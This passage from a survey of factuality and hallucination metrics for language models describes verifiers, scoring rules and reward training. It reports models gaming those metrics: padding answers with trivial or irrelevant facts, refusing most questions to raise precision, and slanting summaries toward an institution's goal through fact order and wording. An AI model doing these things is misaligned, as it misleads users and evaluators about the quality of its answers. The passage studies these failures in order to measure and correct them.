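Generating many full answers is also slow. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, replaced them with short questions about key facts. Their method, ConFactCheck, resembles the question-answering metrics, except that the model answers from memory instead of from a source document:

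1. A program finds the names, dates and numbers in each sentence.
2. A small model writes a question for each of them.
3. A language model answers the questions with little or no randomness.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares each new answer with the original text.
5. For answers that match, a statistical test looks at the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens (words or parts of words). If they are nearly equal, the program treats the match as a lucky guess and flags the fact anyway.

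In one example, a text includes the claim that Argentina won the World Cup in "1978, 1986 and 2006". When asked about the years, the model outputs 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags the years but not the country.

ConFactCheck needed an average of 3.8 model calls per answer on one set of questions, compared with 20 samples for SelfCheckGPT. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4. Across four datasets and two models, it was more accurate than the best version of SelfCheckGPT in three of eight comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four, including both on the GPT-3 passages. Choosing random words instead of names and numbers worked nearly as well, so finding the right phrases seems to matter less than it did for QAFactEval.

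The method also has some of the problems of the older question-answering metrics. Gupta and colleagues mention ambiguous questions such as "Who was the building named after?" The statistical test requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Small trained verifiers

After a program finds a passage, the next step is to judge whether it supports the fact. FActScore's biographies contain 26 to 41 facts on average, so checking each fact against five passages takes 130 to 205 judgments per biography. Small classifiers can make these judgments with much less computation than a large language model.

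AlignScore, from 2023, is a classifier trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and scores every sentence of the generated text against every chunk. The text's overall score is the average of each sentence's best score. This is close to SummaC's method, but the larger chunks let the classifier combine information from neighboring source sentences.

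Small changes in wording can mislead AlignScore. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, give the example of a source that says the Blue Ridge Mountains are about 2,000 feet high. A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but with "2000 ft" it scored 0.02. Changing the name of Napoleon's wife from "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score (0.97). The researchers removed poor training examples, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a new classifier on about a tenth as much data. Its average AUC-ROC over four benchmarks was 83.1%, compared with 79.6% for AlignScore.

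*MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, also relies on carefully built training data. Its developers wanted examples in which a verifier has to combine several sentences and can't succeed by matching words. They had language models create them, GPT-3.5 for the first step and GPT-4 for the rest:

1. Split a human-written claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that support it only when taken together.
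3. Write a document that contains all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. Write another document with one sentence left out, and check that the fact no longer follows. This document doesn't support the claim.

For the fact "The flood stopped work for two months", the two sentences could be "The flood stopped work on August 1" and "Work resumed on October 1". Without the second, the document would still be about the flood and the stoppage, but it wouldn't show how long the stoppage lasted.

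A second procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each part of a document in one sentence, and a program then deletes sentences from that part one at a time to see which facts in the summary lose their support. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets, it had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking the test's roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Language models have since become much cheaper, but a small model that runs on one's own computer is still useful when there are millions of facts to check.

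Splitting the claims into atomic facts before checking them made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy (75.6%) and slightly lowered MiniCheck's (73.3%). Likewise, in the results for TriQua, checking short claims whole worked at least as well as splitting them. Splitting can still help a search program find the right passage.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the simplest verifier to set up. The user puts the evidence and the fact in a prompt and asks whether the evidence supports the fact. The judge needs no special training and can handle long evidence. It can explain its verdict, which a small classifier such as MiniCheck can't do. A strong model can also be accurate, as the largest Qwen model was in the TriQua study.

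Small judges are less reliable. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tested compressed models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompting them to reason step by step about whether news summaries were consistent. The F1 for finding inconsistent summaries was 0.589 with Gemma 2 and 0.321 with Llama 3.1. These models date from 2024, and compression probably made them worse, so the results are weak evidence about large current models.

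### HallDetect

Oukelmoun and colleagues proposed HallDetect in August 2026. It uses a language model to split the generated text into claims and a small NLI model to judge them. The language model copies the claims as literally as possible so that it doesn't accidentally correct an error. A program then divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks of very different lengths.

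This is useful because evidence varies in length. "Work began in June and was paused in August" needs two sentences of the bridge story, and larger chunks can give the NLI model both. But "Nobody was hurt" is easiest to detect in a short chunk.

The NLI model compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, and the two may come from different chunks:

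> score(c) = max P(entailment) − max P(contradiction)

If every claim has a score above zero, HallDetect combines the n scores using their geometric mean, the nth root of their product:

> text score = 1 − (score(c₁) × … × score(cₙ))^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the text score is 1. HallDetect flags every text with a score of 0.5 or more.

On the QAGS data from CNN and the Daily Mail, HallDetect's F1 was between 0.734 and 0.771, depending on which language model extracted the claims. Comparing each summary with five newly generated ones gave an F1 of 0.686 to 0.731, and running the same NLI model on the whole source and summary gave 0.638. HallDetect found at least 96% of the inconsistent summaries, while the NLI model alone found 52%. But HallDetect also flagged many consistent summaries. When Llama extracted the claims, HallDetect found every inconsistent summary, but 42% of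 the summaries it flagged were consistent.

HallDetect did worse on other kinds of text. On summaries of dialogues, its best F1 was 0.362, and more than three quarters of its warnings were false alarms. On medical answers, a simple measure of similarity between source and answer sometimes beat it. Oukelmoun and colleagues haven't yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, which they name as the most important next experiment. They haven't measured running times either, but the design should need little computation, because the language model processes only the generated text and the NLI model uses less than a gigabyte of graphics memory.

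HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims from a text. In a longer text, an error among the remaining claims would go unchecked.

### Contradicted or merely unsupported

The example of the injured worker shows how these verifiers differ. The injury is an intrinsic error if the source document includes "Nobody was hurt" and an extrinsic error if it doesn't.

| Verifier | With "Nobody was hurt" | Without it |
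|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| NLI model with three classes | Contradiction | Neutral |
| HallDetect's claim score | Far below zero | Near zero |

MiniCheck merges contradiction and neutral into one label, leaving only two labels. Two are enough for deciding whether to accept a text, but a person correcting it would want to know whether a claim is contradicted or merely unsupported. A contradicted claim needs to be changed, while an unsupported one could be true and may only need a better source.

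HallDetect makes this distinction, but it can let an unsupported claim through. Suppose the source doesn't include "Nobody was hurt", and the injury claim has an entailment probability of 0.05 and a contradiction probability of 0.03, for a score of 0.02. If the other four claims score 0.9 each, the text score is 0.58, which is high enough for HallDetect to flag the text. If there are nine such claims instead of four, the text score falls to 0.38 and the text passes. If the source did include "Nobody was hurt", the injury claim's score would be negative, and HallDetect would flag the text however many supported claims it contained.

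### How the search for evidence fails

When a checker uses retrieved pages, "unsupported" can mean that the search failed. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore checked this fact only against Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't mention the director, and marked it as unsupported. The film's page would have confirmed it. BAFE's second search is meant for such cases, but it can't help with facts that are hard to find anywhere online, as a worker's injury in a small town might be.

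Evidence can also be spread over several passages. To confirm that the council approved the bridge five months before the flood, a verifier needs the dates of both the approval (March) and the flood (August). If the dates are in different documents, MiniCheck will probably reject the claim, because it checks each document separately and accepts a claim only if one of them supports it. Its developers note that their benchmark doesn't test such claims. HallDetect's largest chunk is the whole source document, but the program cuts off text too long for the NLI model, so evidence near the end of a long document can be lost.

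When sources conflict, the result depends on the verifier's rule. Suppose a generated text says a worker was injured, and one newspaper reported the injury while another reported that nobody was hurt. MiniCheck would accept the claim because one document supports it. If both reports were in one source document, HallDetect would probably reject the claim or score it near zero, because the contradiction would cancel out the support. Neither rule considers which report is newer or more reliable. An early report may be out of date, and *PASS-FC* (2025) points out that search results change over time, so the same text can get a different verdict a month later.

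Ambiguous or missing names can lead the search to the wrong page. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" doesn't identify the film, so a verifier might confirm the claim with a page about another of his films. A search for "Work was paused in August" could return pages about many different building sites. SAFE's revision step is meant to prevent this by having a language model add the missing name, but the model can add the wrong one, as happened with the Mexican wrestler in the DnDScore study.

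An LLM judge may also rely on its training data instead of the evidence. This is often harmless when checking correctness, but it can cause errors when checking consistency. A judge trained on text that describes Peveril Point as a cliff might accept the summary in which a woman fell from "a cliff", even though the strict definition of consistency rules that summary out.

The FIRE experiments show how well a judge can check claims from memory. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 for identifying false claims on three test sets, with and without web search.

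| Test set | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| FELM-WK | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| BingCheck | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Searching helped on only one of the three. It is unclear whether the judge used the pages it found, because a model can answer most of the test set from memory. A better test would use invented stories, like the one about the bridge, which no model could remember from its training.

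## Turning verdicts into a score

Once a verifier has judged every fact, a program combines the verdicts into one score for the text. Averaging the verdicts gives the bridge text a factual precision of 0.8. Under a strict rule, one unsupported fact reduces the whole text's score to 0.

### Average or strict

Min and colleagues chose the average for FActScore because strict scoring hides large differences. In their example, one biography has a precision of 66.7% and another 10%, but both would get 0 under the strict rule. Strict scores also depend heavily on length, because a longer text contains more facts that could be unsupported. The verifier has more chances to make a mistake too, so a long text can easily fail even when nothing in it is wrong.

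The average has the opposite problem, because one invented injury barely lowers the score of a long text. That is little help to an editor deciding whether the text is safe to publish. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark that includes a test of answers based on a given document, uses the strict rule. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

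### Precision, recall and F1@K

A single correct fact gets full marks under both rules. Evaluations of long chatbot answers therefore often add a measure of recall, which requires a budget K, the number of supported facts that a complete answer should contain. If T is the total number of facts in the answer and S is the number that the evidence supports, then:

> precision P = S / T
>
> recall at K = min(1, S / K)
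>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

SAFE introduced this score, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adopted it. The table shows three answers to the same question with K = 20.

| Answer | T | S | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with errors | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Short, all correct | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
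| Long, with errors and ten true but irrelevant facts | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Recall penalizes the short answer, as intended, so it gets the lowest score despite its perfect precision. But the irrelevant facts raise the long answer's score by 0.10, even though they make the answer worse.

K also has no natural value. Song and colleagues use the median number of facts per answer across all the models they compare, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported facts, which is lower. Another common choice is 100, which would reduce the first answer's score from 0.72 to 0.28. A fixed K is even harder to justify for summaries, because a good summary of a short article may need only five facts.

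*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that the behavior of other models can't show how many facts an answer should contain. It instead retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and measures how many of those facts the answer covers. The score therefore depends on the retrieved documents. In the paper's test on biographies, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 9.1% and a precision of 13.3%. Most claims in the study were unsupported rather than contradicted, so the low precision may mean that the evidence was limited.

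### Refusals and texts with no facts

A refusal such as "I don't have any information about this person" contains no errors, and metrics differ widely in how they score it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions with an average precision of 0.7 and declines the other 20.

| Treatment of refusals | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, as FActScore does | 0.70 |
| Count them as 0 | 0.56 |
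| Count them as 1 | 0.76 |

If refusals don't count, a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) tested a published model trained with the KnowRL method on 500 short questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for its base model. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

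Scoring a refusal as 0 gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a completely fabricated answer, but scoring it as 1 gives a perfect score to a model that never answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* deals with this by having LLM judges check whether each answer addresses the request, and it counts answers that don't as inaccurate. An earlier version, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), did the same because short, evasive answers could otherwise score well.

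Texts with no checkable facts raise the same issue, since S/T is undefined when T is 0. Amatya and colleagues gave such texts a precision of 0. One of their models usually answered general instructions in a few words, from which the splitter extracted nothing, so its precision was 0.101. Excluding the answers with no extracted facts would have raised it to 0.781.

### Facts that matter more

Averages usually give every fact the same weight, so an answer can get its most important fact wrong and still score high. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that says the solar system has nine planets and then adds many correct details. In the paper's experiment, a language model changed the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions, and FActScore fell by only about 5% to 7%. Removing the fact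 instead left the score about the same.

To fix this, they have a language model label each fact as vital, okay or less important, and then compute precision for the vital facts alone. Answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 facts, of which four or five were vital, so one wrong vital fact lowers ordinary precision by about 5 points but vital precision by more than 20. A second version applies the strict rule to vital facts only. Both versions detected the errors more reliably than FActScore. The test may be too easy, though, because language models chose both which facts to change and which to label as vital.

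Other methods use graded weights. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a reference answer into points worth 3, 2 or 1, and a missed point lowers the score in proportion to its weight. A separate penalty uses the same weights for points that the answer contradicts. The method needs a reference answer, although a model can write it. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a fact by how many strong models mention it, which would undervalue something important that most models leave out.

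Weights could also help with summaries. If the injury, the approval and the pause in the bridge text each had a weight of 3, and the month of approval and the flood each had a weight of 1, the weighted precision would be 8/11, or 0.73, instead of 0.8. But a summary often doesn't answer a specific question, so it is less clear what to base the weights on.

### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant facts

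Adding easy facts also raises an average. If the bridge text added that the town has a council, that the council makes decisions, that the bridge is a structure, that floods involve water and that August is a month, its precision would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Restating the council's approval five times in different words would have the same effect.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write such biographies on purpose, then developed a filter called Core to remove the padding. Core works between the splitter and the verifier, and selects facts by three rules:

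1. A set share of the selected facts must follow from the sentences they came from.
2. If one fact entails another, Core can select only one of them.
3. Among the sets of facts that meet these conditions, Core selects the one with the highest total weight.

The weight measures how surprising a fact is to someone who knows only trivial things about the topic, such as that the subject of a biography exists and is a person:

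> weight of a fact = −log P(fact | trivial statements about the topic)

A fact with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05 (using natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Core leaves out facts that the trivial statements entail. "The town council approved a new bridge" entails "The council approved a bridge", so Core would keep only the first, more specific fact. Precision is the share of the selected facts that the evidence supports.

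| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to write trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to write trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that knows little about most people, outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points. Core seems to matter less for texts nobody has tried to inflate. In the DnDScore study, Wanner and colleagues found that it changed most scores by less than 2 points. But on ordinary medical answers, it lowered precision from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the filtered scores with human labels, so it is unclear how much of that drop came from removing padding.

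In its basic form, Core doesn't remove facts that are informative but off topic. Removing them requires a relevance filter, usually a language model that is given the question and the fact. SAFE drops irrelevant facts from both S and T, which would return the third answer in the F1@K table to 0.72. FActScore's human annotators instead left them in T but didn't count them as supported. Under that rule, precision would be 18/40 and F1@20 would be 0.60, so the padding would lower the answer's score.

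### Training a model on the metric

These weaknesses matter most when developers use the score as a reward in training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards based on VeriScore. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer was that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, followed by a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

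They then compared several rewards. The last column shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and an LLM judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

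The second reward produced the highest precision and the most supported facts, but the least popular answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. Including an LLM judge's preference in the reward fixed this but lowered precision by about 6 points.

Another option is a strict reward, which gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with this reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The error rate of the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, slightly lower than with a VeriScore reward (40.6%). Its win rate on a general test of chat quality barely changed (54.7% to 53.9%), while the VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2%. With the strict reward, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 facts to 13.6,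 but the number of correct facts stayed almost the same (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

The strict reward has weaknesses too. When training let the model move too far from its original behavior, it learned to write very short, uninformative answers. The verifier checked only for contradictions, so an invented claim that no document mentions would earn the full reward.

### Five training methods on one model

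Amatya and colleagues tested whether such training works when other researchers repeat it. They rebuilt five published methods, first in their original setups and then on one base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They could not fully reproduce any of the original results. To compare the methods on the shared model, they used VeriScore to score answers to about 490 biography prompts and 250 general instructions. The table shows the results for biographies.

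| Method | What the training favors | Facts per answer | Precision | Precision with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | Answers with a high F1@100, and supported sentences | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals over wrong answers | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
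| FactGRPO | Precision, plus a small bonus for relevance | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model lacks the knowledge | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH's lead came from answers that were typically about three words long, and its F1@K was only 0.04. The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's relevance-filtered F1@K on biographies, which was 0.017 higher than the base model's.

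Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favored length, format or brevity instead of factuality. FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, gives −1 to any answer in the wrong format, and its reward was higher for its own model's answers only because the others failed this check. The main term of the reward is S/(T + 1), where S is the number of correct facts and T is the total number of facts. At the same precision, this favors longer answers. An answer with one fact earns 0.5 if it is correct, while an answer with 30 facts earns 0.97 if all are correct. The bonus for relevance is at most 0.1, so an off-topic answer can still score well. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model wrote about garden designers in general and earned 0.93 from the main term, with no relevance bonus.

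KnowRL's reward gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more when p is below two thirds. On biographies, most of KnowRL's reward didn't work as intended, and the answers became longer and less precise. FAITH's short answers probably come from an earlier training stage that used short model answers, since the biographies had already shrunk from 274 words to 3 before the reward was applied.

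The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions for every model that wrote long answers. Even the model that wasn't trained on a factuality reward lost 7 and 13 points, so much of the irrelevant material was there before that training.

The study gives good reason to be cautious about published gains, but it doesn't show that the methods can't work. It used one 8B model, trained each method once, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. It also trained FactGRPO for only about a tenth of the original number of steps. Larger models or longer training might give different results.

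### What moves the score

Evaluation choices changed the scores more than the training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the facts that the web search results supported.

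The choice of K also affected the scores. For biographies, K was 5 when the comparison included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median, and 29 when it came from a single model. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331, but the ranking of the models did not change. Splitting answers into facts was also unstable, as two runs on the same answers produced identical lists less than half the time.

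To check the verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision figures are probably too low. If those rates held for all claims, a measured precision of 35% would mean a true precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough because it ignores the claims on which the annotators disagreed.

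The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops in precision overstate the share of irrelevant material.

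## Errors that facts checked one by one do not show

Suppose the generated text about the bridge reads like this:

> Work on the bridge was paused in August. A flood then damaged the site.

A splitter would probably extract two atomic facts, "Work on the bridge was paused in August" and "A flood damaged the site". The source document supports both, so factual precision is 1. But the text has a discourse link error, because the word "then", which appears in neither fact, puts the flood after the pause, and in the source the flood came first. A reader of the generated text would think that work stopped for some other reason, and might blame the damage on the site being unattended.

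### True events in the wrong order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether metrics detect such errors. Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 cases, 666 from TV series transcripts and 637 from literary works. Each case has a source document (about 4,200 words on average), a correct summary, and false versions of the summary that tell the same events in a different order.

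In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, helped to produce the false versions:

1. The model lists the events of the correct summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list.
3. The model writes a new text one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after everything already in the text.

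The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events have changed places. For n events:

> shuffle degree = (pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A complete reversal has a shuffle degree of 1. The four levels are easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). Lower degrees are harder because small changes are harder to notice. The bridge story has four main events (the approval, the start of work, the flood and the pause), which make six pairs. Swapping the flood and the pause reverses one pair, so the shuffle degree is 1/6 (0.17), close to the extreme level.

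Two annotators checked 200 of the false versions. At every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the correct summary and at least 98% left the events themselves unchanged.

The table gives the AUC-ROC, in percent, of several methods for distinguishing correct summaries from false ones. Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore as the remedy.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
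|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Whole-text judging, Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Whole-text judging, Qwen3 32B | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Whole-text judging, GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

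FActScore did no better than guessing. The same small model did better when it judged the whole text at once, but its score of 64.2% is still poor. AlignScore's small lead over guessing was the same at every level, so it may have nothing to do with order. Even ROUGE reached about 54%. Shuffling events doesn't change which words a text shares with its source, so ROUGE's score probably reflects differences in wording between the original summaries and the rewritten ones.

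Zheng and colleagues also had the summaries retold with flashbacks and similar devices, which change the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happen. The scores hardly changed. The researchers count this as a strength of the existing methods, but a method that ignores order would produce the same result.

### Adding a check on order

DoveScore divides a text's facts into events, such as "A flood damaged the site", and descriptions that hold at any time, such as "The bridge is new". A language model checks each fact against the source document. It then lists the supported events twice, once in the order of the source and once in the order of the generated text.

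> DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions it supports, and α is the share of all facts that are events. O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. In the two-sentence bridge text, both facts are supported events (E = 1, α = 1), but they are in the wrong order (O = 0), so the score is 0.

A single swap lowers the score much less in a longer text. If the text also mentioned the approval and the start of work, O would be 5/6 and the score 0.83. With ten events and one neighboring pair swapped, the score would be 0.98. This may be why DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-text judging at the extreme level.

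DoveScore's average was 14.8 points above FActScore's but only 1 point above whole-text judging with the same model. Its main advantage over whole-text judging is that its separate scores show whether the problem is in the facts or their order. However, it does not check whether one event caused another. For example, "Work began in June, which caused a flood in August" has the events in the right order, so it would get full marks if the splitter dropped "which caused".

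Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, but the evidence on how well they handle reordered stories is indirect. In *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026), an LLM judge decided whether documents matched timelines of about six statements. When the researchers changed one statement in each of 25 timelines to describe a different but plausible course of events, the judge reversed its verdict in 86% of cases. Some of these changes may have affected more than the order. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1 detected 82.7% of reasoning steps altered so that they no longer followed from earlier steps, with a false alarm rate of 11.4%.

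Both results suggest that newer judges can check order and logic when prompted to do so. MontageLie is harder because the sources are long and the judges received only a general prompt about consistency.

### Conditions and causes that the splitter drops

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what is lost when ordinary chatbot answers are split into separate facts. They used SAFE's splitter to extract 451 facts from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators then examined every fact.

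They found 12.7% of the facts incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition, 38% were ambiguous about what they referred to, and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. In one case, the answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewelry. The fact SAFE extracted included the drop but left out the condition. Replacing pronouns with names, the simplest form of decontextualization, can't restore a missing condition.

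The annotators also looked for relations of time, cause or condition that were in the answer but not in the list of facts. On average, an answer had 24.5 extracted facts and 1.24 missing relations. For the bridge text, the missing relation would be "The flood damaged the site after work was paused." If a missing relation is wrong, no later step can detect the error. Stories and accident reports probably lose more relations, because their meaning depends more on order and cause.

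VeriFact, the method from this study, adds a repair step between the splitter and the verifier. Three language models check for incomplete facts and missing relations. When at least one of them flags a problem, a model adds the missing context to the incomplete fact or writes a new fact for the missing relation. Together, the three models found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing relations that human annotators had marked. Individually, they agreed poorly with the annotators (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.33), but a false alarm should do little harm because rewriting a complete fact usually leaves it correct.

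The second test used answers chosen because they had many of these problems. In this test, 56.7% of SAFE's facts were incomplete, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's, and SAFE missed 1.22 relations per answer, compared with VeriFact's 0.76. GPT-4o counted the problems and was also one of the three models in the repair step, which could have favored VeriFact. But a version that used only the other two models did nearly as well, with 26.3% of its facts incomplete. Another method missed only 0.51 relations per answer without a repair step, because it extracts fewer and longer facts.

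When people manually added missing information to the facts, the automatic verifier changed its verdict on 24.9% of them. It judged far fewer facts to be supported and more to be contradicted, so scores based on incomplete facts may be too high. In the DnDScore study, by contrast, adding context raised the scores. That context mostly identified people and things, whereas many facts in the first study were missing conditions. Neither study compared the verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear whether the additions made the scores more accurate.

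### True statements that mislead

A text can also mislead by leaving something out:

> The town council approved a new bridge in March. Work began in June.

Both sentences are correct and in the right order, but a reader would assume that the work is still going on. The text is factually consistent, so a consistency metric should accept it, and a method that judges the whole text would accept it too. *RCMN* (2026) calls this fault misleadingness, a gap between the interpretation that a message encourages and the one that the evidence justifies, which can exist even if every statement is true.

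Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how often a subset of true facts gives a misleading picture of a case. They gave groups of language models different facts about 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news issues, and had each group discuss its case for three rounds. The models mentioned fewer of the facts in each round. GPT-5 then judged whether the facts that at least one model still mentioned would be misleading about the case.

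| After round | Moral disputes: misleading | News issues: misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 58.4% |

All the remaining facts came from the original case, so their factual precision would be 1. The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that disappeared. These percentages may be too high, because GPT-5 could answer only "misleading" or "not misleading" and may have labelled merely incomplete sets of facts as misleading. No people checked these verdicts, and a group discussion may lose different facts than a summary does.

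Models can also slant a text without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. The models wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly affected which facts they included, and with GPT-5.4 it had no effect on the balance between favorable and unfavorable facts. But the share of pairs in which the favorable fact came first rose by 6 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and by 17 points with DeepSeek v4 in thinking mode. The wording also became more favorable. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". With only six facts to report, the models had little reason to omit any, so the result may not apply to summaries of long documents.

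Detecting an omission requires checking in the opposite direction, from the source document to the generated text. The coverage scores of QuestEval and LongSumEval do this by taking questions from the source and testing whether the generated text answers them. The bridge text above, for example, would not answer "What happened in August?" But every summary omits something, so a checker also needs to decide which omissions matter.

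Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets the case. When human annotators checked these labels, the match rate was 77%, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem in news previews, the short teasers people see before opening an article. It includes only stories that readers can't interpret properly without certain information, such as why something happened.

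LLM judges tend to rate incomplete texts too highly. C2-Faith deleted steps from the middle of chains of reasoning and asked GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how complete the chains were. All three gave scores that were too high.

### When splitting helps

Splitting causes some of these problems, so it is worth doing only if it also brings a benefit. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared verifiers with and without splitting. They used three splitters, searched for evidence on each part separately, and combined the results into one verdict per text. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for claims from Wikipedia (about 34 tokens each) and ChatGPT answers (about 67 tokens each). The MiniCheck model is a larger version with 7 billion parameters.

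| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
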